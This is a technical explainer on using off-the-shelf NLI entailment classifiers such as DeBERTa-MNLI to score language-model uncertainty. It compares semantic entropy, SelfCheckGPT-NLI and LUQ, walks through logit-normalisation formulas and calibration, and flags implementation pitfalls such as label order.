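# Measuring a language model's uncertainty with off-the-shelf entailment models

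## Why an entailment model is used to measure uncertainty

A large language model writes a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so readers need some other signal of when to doubt it. The field of uncertainty quantification tries to provide that signal as a number. One widely used method asks the model the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree. A second, much smaller model often does the checking. It classifies whether one text supports another, contradicts it, or does neither, a task called natural language inference (NLI).

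A language model can answer the same question differently each time because it picks its words partly by chance. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and draws one of them. A complete answer drawn this way is called a sample. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) includes some samples from Llama 2 Chat, a model from Meta. When the model was asked which European country has fado as its national music, the samples were almost word for word the same, and all of them named Portugal. Three samples for a question about refineries and power plants were worded differently, but all placed them in the industrial sector of construction. When asked about the function of the protein STARD10, the model described it as a regulator of the cell's skeleton in one sample, of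 meiosis in another, and of fat metabolism in a third.

A small change in wording can also change the meaning. In the same paper, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong by one letter. A useful uncertainty score should be low for the fado and refinery examples and high for STARD10 and sotorasib.

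An uncertainty score can be computed from a model's token probabilities, but multiplying them together gives the probability of an exact string of words, not of its meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) illustrate the problem in *Semantic Uncertainty*. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy of this distribution (a measure of spread that is zero when one outcome is certain) is 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy is still 0.94, although the two Paris answers have a combined probability of 0.9. Semantic entropy adds together the probabilities of answers with the same meaning before measuring the spread, which gives 0.33 in this example. Longer answers also tend to get lower probabilities whatever they mean, because each extra token multiplies in another number below one.

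Output probabilities are also often unavailable. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) designed *SelfCheckGPT* for systems like ChatGPT, which might return only text. Farquhar and colleagues could not get output probabilities from GPT-4 when they ran their experiments, though OpenAI made them available later. Probabilities from another model are a poor substitute. When Manakul and colleagues scored GPT-3's passages using its own average token probabilities, the scores had a correlation of 57 (out of 100) with human judgements of accuracy. The same calculation using probabilities from LLaMA, an open model, gave a correlation of 22.

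Counting shared words is the least computationally demanding way to compare the text of two answers. Jaccard similarity divides the number of distinct words two answers share by the number of distinct words in both together. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) point out in *Generating with Confidence* that it ignores word order and misses negation. "Fado is the national music of Portugal" and "Fado is not the national music of Portugal" contradict each other, but they share seven of eight words and score 0.88. The first sentence and the one-word answer "Portugal" can give the same answer to a question, but they score only 0.14. "10 cents" and "$0.10" score zero, and Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) use this pair in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* to explain why answers need to be compared by meaning.

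### Natural language inference

Developers train an NLI classifier to compare the meanings of two texts. It takes a premise, which it treats as given, and a hypothesis, which it assesses against the premise. *When Truth Matters* (Gubelmann, Kalouli and colleagues, 2023) summarises the three labels. Entailment means that if the premise is correct, the hypothesis must be too. Contradiction means that the two cannot both be correct. Neutral covers everything else.

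The instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave to their annotators contain an example of each, all for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction |

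Entailment can hold in only one direction. "Two dogs are running outdoors" entails "There are animals outdoors", but the reverse is not true, because the animals might be cows. Checking whether two answers mean the same thing therefore requires running the classifier in both directions.

Whether two sentences contradict each other can depend on whether they refer to the same thing. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic, which conflict only if they are about the same boat. Bowman and colleagues dealt with this by having both sentences describe a single photo. In uncertainty estimation, the question provides a similar shared context, since all the samples are attempts to answer it, but the classifier can use the question only if it is part of the input. Kuhn and colleagues include it because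 "Paris." on its own is not a statement and entails nothing about France.

Bowman and colleagues' Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 crowdworkers read photo captions, without seeing the photos, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The corpus is narrow because captions describe simple visible scenes. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI to broaden the coverage. It has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, fiction, travel guides, government documents and the report of the 9/11 Commission. These genres cover a broad range of everyday English, but Williams and colleagues deliberately excluded any whose content would be too hard for untrained annotators. This limitation matters when a classifier trained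 on MultiNLI is used on text about oncology or contract law. According to Gubelmann and colleagues, MultiNLI has arguably become the most widely used dataset for training NLI models.

### What the classifier does with a pair

Most of this work uses some version of DeBERTa as the classifier. He, Liu and colleagues built it at Microsoft and described it in *DeBERTa* (2020). It is a transformer, the same broad family of neural network as a chatbot, but here it is used to label text rather than write it. The network first learns to fill in hidden words in 78 gigabytes of ordinary text, and developers then fine-tune it on labelled pairs from a dataset such as MultiNLI. DeBERTa's main novelty is that it represents each word with two vectors, one for content and one for position, and uses both to compute how strongly one word should influence another.

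At run time, software joins the premise and the hypothesis into one sequence with a separator between them. The network processes the whole sequence at once, so a "not" in one sentence can affect how it represents the matching verb in the other. Its last layer outputs three logits, one per label, which are raw scores that can be positive or negative and have no fixed sum. There is more than one way to turn them into a probability.

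He and colleagues report that the 24-layer "large" version picks the correct MultiNLI label 91.1% of the time. A single annotator's label matches the majority label on 88.7% of validated judgements, so on the dataset it was trained on, the classifier agrees with the majority about as often as one annotator does.

Anyone can download such a classifier. The page for one of them on Hugging Face, a public repository of models, gives a few lines of ready-to-run code, the training datasets (SNLI and MultiNLI), and the order of the three scores (contradiction, entailment, neutral). A program that assumes a different order may treat neutral scores as entailment. "Off-the-shelf" means that researchers use a public classifier like this without training it further for their task. For example, *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) checks scientific claims with a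 public DeBERTa model and does no fine-tuning on its own benchmark. Researchers use the term a little loosely. *LUQ* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the "off-the-shelf" model of Kuhn and colleagues with its own choice, a newer DeBERTa fine-tuned on MultiNLI. Both fit the definition, because both are general classifiers that nobody adapted to the questions under study.

Language models have changed a great deal since 2020, but the entailment classifiers used to measure their uncertainty have changed less. For example, *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov et al., November 2026) drew answers from fine-tuned copies of Google's Gemma 4 and used GPT-5.6 Luna to mark them right or wrong, but used DeBERTa-large fine-tuned on MultiNLI to decide which answers shared a meaning.

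### From comparisons to a score

Lin and colleagues describe a procedure with three steps: drawing several samples for the same question, computing a similarity for each pair of samples, and combining the similarities into one score. The NLI classifier is used in the second step. Methods differ most in the last step. Some average the similarities, while others group answers with the same meaning and measure how the answers are spread across the groups.

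Ten samples make 45 pairs, or 90 runs of the classifier if it checks each pair in both directions. Kuhn and colleagues argue that one comparison takes less time than generating a single token from the main model. They say their classifier, the "large" version, has 1.5 billion parameters, but He and colleagues' paper gives that figure for a 48-layer version, so a comparison probably takes even less time than they suggest. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples per question for sentence-length answers, and Manakul and colleagues used 20 per passage.

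Manakul and colleagues reason that agreement between samples is evidence of truth because a model's samples will contain the same facts when it has learned a subject well and will differ when it is making things up. This works only for errors that vary between samples. If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it every time, the samples agree and the uncertainty score is low. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help in this case. Samples can also disagree when none of them is wrong. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl. As of 2023, both 2017 and 2018 were defensible answers, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season.

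The combined score can measure either uncertainty or confidence, which the literature often mixes up. Lin and colleagues use "uncertainty" to mean the spread of the model's answers to a question, so each question has one value. Confidence belongs to one particular answer. If eight of ten samples name Portugal, one names Spain and one names Italy, uncertainty for the question is fairly low, confidence in "Portugal" is high and confidence in "Spain" is low. Lin and colleagues found that confidence better predicts whether a given response is correct, which makes sense because a measure of spread gives "Portugal" and "Spain" the same number.

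### How researchers grade the scores

Most papers grade an uncertainty score by how well it predicts mistakes, most commonly using AUROC. This is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.790 with semantic entropy and 0.691 with entropy computed from token probabilities alone, across 30 combinations of task and model.

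AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes precision (the share of flagged items that are truly wrong) as the threshold loosens to raise recall (the share of wrong items that are flagged). Random guessing scores the share of the target class in the data, rather than a fixed 50. Manakul and colleagues had annotators check 1,908 sentences by GPT-3, and 73% contained errors. On this dataset, an AUC-PR of 75 is barely better than chance for finding the false sentences but would be very good for finding the true ones, where chance is 27.

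Longer texts can be partly right, so researchers correlate the score with a measure of factuality. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how closely their rankings of the texts agree. Zhang and colleagues correlate uncertainty with factuality, so a good result is strongly negative. Their best is −0.85, for Gemini 1.0 Pro. Manakul and colleagues correlate their score with human ratings of inaccuracy, so a good result is positive.

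AUROC and Spearman correlation depend only on how a score ranks answers, so a score can do well on both and still be useless as a literal probability of error. All of these measures also require a criterion for which answers count as correct. Liang and colleagues complain that papers often leave that criterion implicit and then compare results that rely on different criteria.

### The assumption about knowledge

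A small public classifier checks the output of a far larger language model. Lin and colleagues briefly argue that the classifier can be small because judging whether one text follows from another is much easier than answering questions, and that it does not need to know what the language model knows.

This seems right for fado. To recognize "Portugal" and "Spain" as rival answers, the classifier only needs to treat them as different countries, which requires no knowledge of Portuguese music. The case of sotorasib is less clear, because the classifier has to treat the difference between G12C and G12D as decisive even though the two answers otherwise match. It is hard to see how training on photo captions, phone calls and travel guides would have taught it to do that.

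## From three logits to one entailment probability

An NLI classifier affects the uncertainty score only through the three logits it outputs for each pair of texts, for entailment, neutral and contradiction. Most scoring methods need one number per pair, so researchers combine the logits, and they do this in several ways. The choice of method hardly matters when the pair is a clear entailment or a clear contradiction, but it matters a great deal when the most likely label is neutral, which happens often in long answers.

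### Two formulas

Call the logits l_e, l_n and l_c. The three-way softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so the entailment probability is

p_e = exp(l_e) / (exp(l_e) + exp(l_n) + exp(l_c))

Replacing the numerator with exp(l_n) or exp(l_c) gives the neutral probability p_n or the contradiction probability p_c, and the three probabilities add up to 1. Lin and colleagues compute their similarities this way.

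Manakul and colleagues in SelfCheckGPT and Zhang and colleagues in LUQ use two-way normalisation, which leaves the neutral logit out:

P(entail) = exp(l_e) / (exp(l_e) + exp(l_c))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(l_e) turns this into 1 / (1 + exp(−(l_e − l_c))), the logistic function of l_e − l_c. The result is 0.5 when the logits are equal, 0.73 when l_e is higher by 1, and 0.95 when it is higher by 3. Dividing top and bottom by the softmax total instead gives p_e / (p_e + p_c), the probability of entailment given that the pair is not neutral. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity "contrasted entailment".

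The assumption is harmless when neutral is unlikely. But suppose the logits for entailment, neutral and contradiction are (−2, 5, −1). The three-way softmax gives neutral 0.997, contradiction 0.002 and entailment 0.001, while two-way normalisation gives entailment 0.27. If the entailment and contradiction logits are swapped, giving (−1, 5, −2), neutral stays at 0.997 but the two-way score rises to 0.73. Both pairs are almost certainly neutral, but the small difference between the other two probabilities makes the first look mostly contradicted and the second mostly supported.

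This difference probably doesn't mean much. Developers normally train a classifier to minimise the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. For a pair labelled neutral, that loss is −log p_n, which stays the same if l_e and l_c are swapped. In both examples the loss is about 0.003, close to its minimum of zero, so further training on such pairs would barely change the logits. The difference may still carry some signal, because the network learns from other pairs what a contradiction looks like, but the neutral pairs never directly trained it on which of l_e and l_c should be larger.

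### The case for leaving neutral out

Ignoring the neutral class makes the entailment and contradiction probabilities sum to 1, so a single number describes both. Manakul and colleagues say that it also keeps the probability between 0 and 1, but the three-way softmax does this too.

Zhang and colleagues give a more substantial reason, which is that neutral sentences generally do not affect a response's overall factuality. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make the same case in their paper on *AGSC*, a later method for long answers. They describe neutral sentences as typically irrelevant information or chit-chat, and say that removing the neutral score amplifies the tendency towards entailment or contradiction without reversing it. They are right that it does not reverse the tendency, since the two-way score is above 0.5 exactly when p_e is greater than p_c. But the amplification is the problem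 in the example above, where a difference of less than 0.002 between p_e and p_c moves the score 0.23 away from 0.5.

The argument also treats "neutral" as a property of a sentence, when it describes the sentence's relation to one sample. Suppose a model's biography of a chemist mentions that she studied in Leeds, and none of the other samples mention her education. Every pair is neutral, but the sentence still makes a factual claim, and a detail that appears in only one sample out of ten could easily be invented. The argument also calls for excluding chit-chat, but dropping the neutral logit doesn't do this. A chit-chat sentence still gets a score between 0 and 1, which is averaged with the others.

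Luo and colleagues criticise LUQ for discarding the neutral label, which they found applied to 40–70% of the sentences in their data. On biographies, the average probability of the neutral label for those sentences was above 0.95, so the logits in the example are not unusual. Their method first averages a sentence's three-way probabilities over all the other samples. If neutral is highest, the method compares the probabilities of entailment and contradiction. If they differ by 0.1 or less, it skips the sentence. If they differ by more, it has a language model split the sentence into short single claims and scores those instead. The remaining scores still come from the two-way formula.

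The 40–70% figure may not carry over to other methods, because Luo and colleagues describe the sentence as the premise and the other response as the hypothesis, while Zhang and colleagues do the opposite. If Luo and colleagues' code matches their description, a short sentence has to entail a chunk of a longer text. It will rarely do so, which would raise the share of neutral labels.

### Why choosing entailment over contradiction changes nothing

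Zhang and colleagues say they use P(entail) rather than P(contradict) because responses can be largely irrelevant without contradicting each other, and this irrelevance indicates uncertainty. They credit the point to Lin and colleagues, and it holds in that paper. With a three-way softmax, 1 − p_c equals p_e + p_n, so a similarity based on the absence of contradiction exceeds one based on entailment by the neutral probability.

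Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a question about why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating. The reference answer is close quarters and poor hygiene. A model's ten answers included "a large flock of birds", "Soldiers returning from battle" and "because they were". Few of these contradict each other, so the contradiction-based score indicated low uncertainty. The entailment-based score correctly indicated high uncertainty, because the answers do not support each other.

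For a given sentence and sample, LUQ measures uncertainty as 1 − P(entail) and SelfCheckGPT uses P(contradict). With two-way normalisation, these are always equal. For example, both methods give an irrelevant answer with logits of (−1, 5, −2) a support of 0.73. LUQ correlated better with factuality than SelfCheckGPT in most of Zhang and colleagues' tests, but the explanation must be something other than this measure, such as which responses each method scores.

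### What to do with a neutral pair

Each formula in effect assigns a value to the case where one sample neither supports nor contradicts another. The table shows the scores that five of these formulas give to the two neutral examples, a clear entailment, and a clear contradiction. For all five, a higher score means more support.

| Logits (entailment, neutral, contradiction) | p_e | Two-way P(entail) | 1 − p_c | p_e + half of p_n | Most probable label |
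|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, −1, −2) | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | entailment |
| (−1, 5, −2) | 0.002 | 0.731 | 0.999 | 0.501 | neutral |
| (−2, 5, −1) | 0.001 | 0.269 | 0.998 | 0.499 | neutral |
| (−2, −1, 5) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.002 | contradiction |

The formulas agree on the first and last rows. In the middle rows, p_e is about 0, so a neutral pair counts as a lack of support, whereas with 1 − p_c it counts as nearly full agreement.

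Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, use 1 − p_c. They run the classifier on both orders of the two answers and average the results to reduce any bias from their order. This makes sense for contradiction, which is logically symmetric. An average of p_e over both orders would be harder to interpret, because entailment depends on direction. Averaging would not help with neutral pairs in any case, because if the reversed pair has similar logits, the average stays close to 1.

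Chen and Mueller also warn that contradiction probabilities can be unreliable for single-word answers, which the training data probably represents poorly. They therefore give the NLI similarity a weight of 0.8 and add 0.2 if the two answers match exactly.

Giving neutral half credit, p_e + p_n/2, puts neutral pairs in the middle of the scale. Since the three probabilities sum to 1, this score equals 1/2 + (p_e − p_c)/2, so it ranks individual pairs in the same order as the entailment probability minus the contradiction probability. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a version of that subtraction to check claims against a document. It takes the highest p_e over all chunks of the document and subtracts the highest p_c, which can come from a different chunk. If every chunk is mostly neutral, the score is near zero.

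Keeping only the most probable label also gives the two neutral examples the same result, but it discards how close the decision was. A pair with 0.51 for entailment and 0.49 for neutral counts the same as one with 0.99 for entailment.

*Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) skips the conversion to probabilities and uses l_c − l_e as its score, which is the logarithm of the two-way odds of contradiction. For a single comparison, this score ranks answers in the same order as the two-way P(contradict), so the AUROC would be identical. Averages over several samples can rank answers differently, because a logit difference has no upper limit and one extreme pair can outweigh many moderate ones.

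### Which formula works best

Bouchard and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of the formulas. They had five language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, write 500 biographies and 400 short texts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. They split each response into sentences and, separately, into single claims, then used a DeBERTa-large classifier trained on MultiNLI to compare each sentence or claim with ten other samples. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, also graded the sentences and claims against Wikipedia. The columns below differ only in the formula used, and they show the reported AUROCs averaged over the five models.

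| Texts and unit scored | p_e | Two-way | 1 − p_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, claims | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Science and geography, claims | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Biographies, sentences | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Science and geography, sentences | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

For claims, p_e ranked first for all five models on both sets of texts. The differences are modest but consistent, and using p_e requires no extra computation because the classifier computes the neutral logit anyway.

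The results are more mixed for whole responses. Bouchard and colleagues averaged the scores within each response and correlated them with the share of correct claims or sentences. For claims in biographies, p_e was again the best of the three, with Pearson correlations of 0.56 to 0.73, against 0.40 to 0.68 for the two-way score. But when they averaged over sentences, the two-way score was best for both Gemini models, and 1 − p_c was best for GPT-4o and Llama 4. On the science and geography texts, 1 − p_c correlated better than p_e even for claims. One possible reason is that two accurate descriptions of a mountain can mention different facts. A response then gets a lower p_e for including something the other samples left out, even if it is true.

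Lin and colleagues compared p_e with 1 − p_c on short answers, in 12 combinations of four language models and three question sets. Their claim that p_e consistently performs best slightly overstates their results. With one of their confidence measures, an answer's average similarity to all the samples, p_e was far ahead for two older models on Natural Questions, a set of difficult factual questions. The AUROC was 0.840 against 0.734 for LLaMA, and 0.835 against 0.718 for OPT. However, 1 − p_c was ahead in five of the 12 combinations, including all three with GPT-3.5, though never by more than 0.016. The difference between models may arise because weaker ones produce more answers like "a large flock of birds", which are irrelevant rather than contradictory.

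The evidence on partial credit is thin. Luo and colleagues tested it on text from GPT-4.1 mini, giving the neutral probability a weight of 0.5 instead of applying their rule for skipping or splitting neutral sentences. On biographies, the Pearson correlation between uncertainty and factuality was −0.564, somewhat stronger than the −0.512 they got with no special treatment of neutral sentences, but the Spearman correlation was about the same. On LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, partial credit weakened the Pearson correlation from −0.292 to −0.198. Their full rule reached −0.708 on biographies and −0.370 on LongFact. These results suggest that neutral pairs are too varied for one fixed value, although the full rule left the Spearman correlation on LongFact unchanged at −0.461.

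*CLATTER* (2025) tests the neutral label in a different setting, where a language model rather than a small classifier judges whether a source supports a claim. Asking the model to separate "neutral" from "contradiction", instead of using one "not supported" label, raised accuracy by nearly one point on average, a small gain given samples of 100 examples per dataset. *CLATTER* attributes the gain to the model examining the source more closely when it has to make the extra distinction. That explanation would not apply to a classifier with three fixed outputs.

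For ranking individual claims, p_e is the better default. For whole responses, the choice depends on the texts and is worth checking on some labelled examples.

### Checkpoints and input order

A correct formula can still give wrong results if the program reads the logits in the wrong order. The order differs between checkpoints, the files of trained weights that developers distribute. The Hugging Face checkpoint mentioned earlier outputs its logits in the order contradiction, entailment, neutral. Suppose a program reads them as entailment, neutral, contradiction and applies two-way normalisation. A clear entailment, with logits of 5 for entailment, −1 for neutral and −2 for contradiction, arrives as (−2, 5, −1) and scores 0.27. A clear contradiction, with logits of −2 for entailment, −1 for neutral and 5 for contradiction, arrives as (5, −2, −1) and scores 0.998. The error is easy to miss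 because the program doesn't crash and every score is a plausible number between 0 and 1.

*StepGap* (2026) describes an automatic check of the label order. When the program starts, it gives the classifier "A cat is an animal." as both premise and hypothesis and takes the highest output to be entailment. This distinguishes the two orders that the paper lists. It would not distinguish (entailment, neutral, contradiction) from (entailment, contradiction, neutral), so a careful user would add a second test with an obvious contradiction.

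The checkpoint that Manakul released for SelfCheckGPT returns only entailment and contradiction, in that order. According to Hugging Face's *DeBERTa-v3 (large) fine-tuned to Multi-NLI (MNLI)*, training used all three labels, but the released version has no neutral output. The page's example tests whether a news sentence about the footballer Kyle Walker staying on as Manchester City captain after "reports about his private life" supports the statement that he has a personal issue. The checkpoint gives 0.708 for entailment and 0.292 for contradiction. A user cannot tell from these scores whether the classifier was confident or gave most of the probability to neutral. If the neutral probability was 0.9, for example, the three-way entailment probability would be only 0.07. Comparing the formulas requires a checkpoint with all three outputs.

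This checkpoint also takes the hypothesis first and the premise second. Manakul and colleagues' paper describes the opposite order, with the sampled passage before the sentence under test. The example code for the other checkpoint on Hugging Face also puts the premise first ("A man is eating pizza", then "A man eats something"). A program that follows the paper's description but uses the released weights would therefore reverse each pair. That can turn a supported sentence into a neutral one, and the error would not be visible because the checkpoint has no neutral output.

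Another mistake is to load a model that has not been trained for entailment. In the forum thread *DeBERTa use for NLI tasks*, a user tried to classify "Two women are embracing while holding to go packages" against "The men are fighting outside a deli". The program gave scores for entailment and neutral but never for contradiction. The user had loaded "deberta-large", the general language model, and a reply pointed out that it had not been fine-tuned on MultiNLI. The fine-tuned version, which Bouchard and colleagues used, is "deberta-large-mnli". When the general model is loaded for classification, the software adds a new output layer with random weights. That layer has two outputs by default, which would explain the missing third score. Here the missing score revealed the mistake, but code written for a two-output checkpoint would have run normally and produced meaningless probabilities.

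Implementations of the same method can also use different formulas. The version of SelfCheckGPT-NLI in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements, uses a different classifier from the original and computes the contradiction probability over all three classes. For logits of (−2, 5, −1), it would give a contradiction score of 0.002, while the original formula gives 0.73.

### Are the probabilities calibrated?

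A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the pairs it scores at 0.8 for entailment are entailments. Bouchard and colleagues call NLI a source of "calibrated semantic signals" when they review earlier work, but their own experiments give little support for using the scores as probabilities.

Bouchard and colleagues measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions with similar scores, compares each group's average score with the share that was correct, and averages the gaps. For sentences in biographies, the error was 0.13 to 0.17 with p_e, 0.15 to 0.43 with the two-way score and 0.41 to 0.55 with 1 − p_c. About 35–53% of those sentences were fully correct. Because 1 − p_c is close to 1 for every neutral pair, it probably overstates support greatly. They conclude that poor calibration limits the use of their scores as probabilities,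 even where the scores rank claims well.

These errors measure how far the scores are from factual accuracy, but the classifier learned to predict entailment. A perfectly calibrated entailment probability would be the chance that one text entails another, so it should be high even for a misconception that a model repeats in every sample.

*Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (2019) argues that fixed NLI labels hide differences in probability. Two hypotheses can both be labeled neutral even though one is very likely given its premise and the other is very unlikely. A classifier could therefore predict every label correctly and still not estimate how probable a hypothesis is.

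There is also evidence that different classifiers' probabilities are not on the same scale. *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* (2023) used four classifiers to decide whether documents supported sentences in an answer, and searched for the entailment threshold that gave each one the best F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall). The best thresholds were 0.03, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The exact values are unreliable because the dataset was small and the search used the test data. But a spread this wide would be surprising if a probability of 0.2 meant the same thing for every classifier.

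The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant T before computing probabilities. This is separate from the temperature that controls how varied a language model's samples are. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. Developers normally choose T so that the probabilities fit a set of labelled pairs. Lin and colleagues instead chose T from seven values ranging from 0.1 to 7, using 1,000 questions set aside for tuning, so they tuned it to improve the final uncertainty measure rather than the accuracy of the NLI probabilities.

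Varying the temperature within the range they searched can change a score greatly. For logits of (−2, 5, −1), two-way normalisation gives 0.00005 at T = 0.1 and 0.46 at T = 7. The three-way p_e rises from 0.001 at T = 1 to 0.21 at T = 7. But temperature cannot move a two-way score across 0.5, because dividing l_e − l_c by a positive number never changes its sign. It also cannot bring back the neutral logit, so it does not fix the problem with neutral pairs.

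Changing the temperature also leaves the two-way ranking of individual pairs unchanged, but it can reorder averages. Suppose one sentence has differences l_e − l_c of 6 and −1 against two samples, and another has 0.6 against both. At T = 1 their average support scores are 0.63 and 0.65, so the second sentence looks slightly better supported. At T = 3 the averages are 0.65 and 0.55, so the first looks clearly better supported. If a method averages support scores, even its ranking of sentences therefore depends on the temperature.

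A user who only needs to flag doubtful claims can use uncalibrated scores and choose a threshold on labelled examples. Bouchard and colleagues tested how well such thresholds transfer, using responses from Llama 4. When they scored claims from biographies with p_e, a threshold tuned on other biographies gave an F1 score of 0.840, and one tuned on the science and geography texts gave 0.812.

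## Scoring each sentence against the other samples

A long answer contains many statements, which can be a mix of right and wrong, and a single entailment probability for two whole answers lumps them together. When Zhang and colleagues applied methods designed for short answers to texts of a few hundred words, the pairs of answers scored as unexpectedly similar. Like Manakul and colleagues before them, they instead took one sentence at a time and measured how strongly each of the other samples supports it.

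### SelfCheckGPT-NLI

The NLI version of SelfCheckGPT scores one main answer:

1. The language model writes the main answer at temperature 0, which removes the randomness from its choice of words.
2. It writes N more answers to the same prompt at temperature 1. Manakul and colleagues used N = 20.
3. Software splits the main answer into sentences. For each sentence and each sample, the NLI classifier takes the whole sample as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis, and two-way normalisation gives P(contradict).
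4. The average of P(contradict) over the N samples is the sentence's score. The average over all the sentences is the score for the whole answer.

A sentence's score is near 0 if the samples agree with it and near 1 if they contradict it. Since P(contradict) is 1 − P(entail) here, the score is also one minus the sentence's average support score. The procedure uses the samples only as evidence and does not score their sentences.

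### LUQ

LUQ scores the samples' sentences too. Zhang and colleagues' formulas use n both for the number of extra samples and for the number of sentences in an answer, so it is clearer to use separate letters. Call the main answer r_0 and the samples r_1 to r_N, which makes N + 1 answers. Answer r_i has M_i sentences, and a(i, j, k) is the support score of its sentence j given another answer r_k. The confidence in answer r_i is the average support over all its sentences and all the other answers:

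C(i) = (1 / (N × M_i)) × the sum of a(i, j, k) over every sentence j and every k other than i

The uncertainty for the question is the average shortfall over all the answers:

U = (1 / (N + 1)) × the sum of (1 − C(i)) over i = 0 to N

With the same classifier and samples, 1 − C(0) equals SelfCheckGPT-NLI's score for the main answer. LUQ repeats that calculation, treating each sample in turn as the main answer, and averages the results to get U. C(i) therefore measures confidence, and U measures uncertainty.

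### A worked example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method with an example about Ramesses IV. The samples agree that he was the third pharaoh of Egypt's 20th Dynasty but give different dates for his reign. Suppose the main answer has one sentence on each point, and there are three samples, with the invented support scores below.

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
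| Sentence 1 (dynasty) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.940 |
| Sentence 2 (dates of reign) | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.417 |
| Average of both sentences | 0.925 | 0.525 | 0.585 | 0.678 |

SelfCheckGPT-NLI gives the first sentence a score of 0.06 and the second 0.58, so a threshold of 0.5 flags only the dates. The whole answer scores 0.32, which looks fairly safe. Two sentences with a support of 0.678 each would give the same result, though neither would stand out as doubtful. The problem gets worse in longer answers. If the answer had eight more sentences with an average support of 0.94, its confidence would rise to 0.89, but the dates would be just as doubtful.

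LUQ repeats this calculation for each of the three samples to get the uncertainty, U. If their confidences were 0.70, 0.55 and 0.60, U would be 1 − (0.678 + 0.70 + 0.55 + 0.60) / 4, or 0.37.

One alternative is to give the whole answer the score of its weakest part. Bouchard and colleagues tried this and found it lowered the Pearson correlation with factuality by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. That makes sense because factuality here means the share of correct statements, and one weak statement is little evidence about the rest. A reader who wants to know which statement to check should keep the separate scores.

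### LUQ-Pair and LUQ-Atomic

Zhang and colleagues suspected that long premises make the classifier less accurate. LUQ-Pair therefore compares a sentence with each sentence of the other answer separately and keeps the highest support score. If the other answer has eight sentences and one of them gives the same dates for Ramesses IV, that sentence alone determines the score.

This has some disadvantages. A sentence that gives both a birthplace and a birth year may get little support if the sample mentions them in separate sentences. A premise such as "He won it in 1998" also loses its meaning without the sentence before it. And taking the maximum works badly with two-way normalisation, because a neutral pair can get almost any score. If a sample does not mention the dates, LUQ-Pair takes the highest of eight more or less arbitrary numbers, which may well be high.

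LUQ-Atomic scores atomic facts, which are short statements that each make a single claim, instead of sentences. ChatGPT first splits each answer into these facts, and the classifier then compares each fact with the other whole answers. "She was born in Leeds in 1920 and studied chemistry" becomes three facts, so a wrong birth year no longer lowers the score of a correct birthplace.

### How many classifier runs each method needs

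Suppose there are N samples besides the main answer, and every answer has M sentences. SelfCheckGPT-NLI compares each sentence of the main answer with each sample, which takes M × N runs of the classifier. LUQ does this for all N + 1 answers, which takes M × N × (N + 1) runs, and LUQ-Pair replaces each of those runs with M shorter ones. LUQ-Atomic takes A × N × (N + 1) runs, where A is the number of facts per answer. The last column assumes N = 10, M = 8 and A = 25.

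| Method | Classifier runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | M × N | 80 |
| LUQ | M × N × (N + 1) | 880 |
| LUQ-Pair | M² × N × (N + 1) | 7,040 |
| LUQ-Atomic | A × N × (N + 1) | 2,750, plus 11 calls to a language model |

Zhang and colleagues' appendix gives different counts, with M × M runs for LUQ and N × M² for LUQ-Pair. The LUQ count cannot be right, because it does not depend on the number of samples. The LUQ-Pair count is correct for scoring a single answer. Scoring a single answer with LUQ would take N × M runs, so M × M may be a typo.

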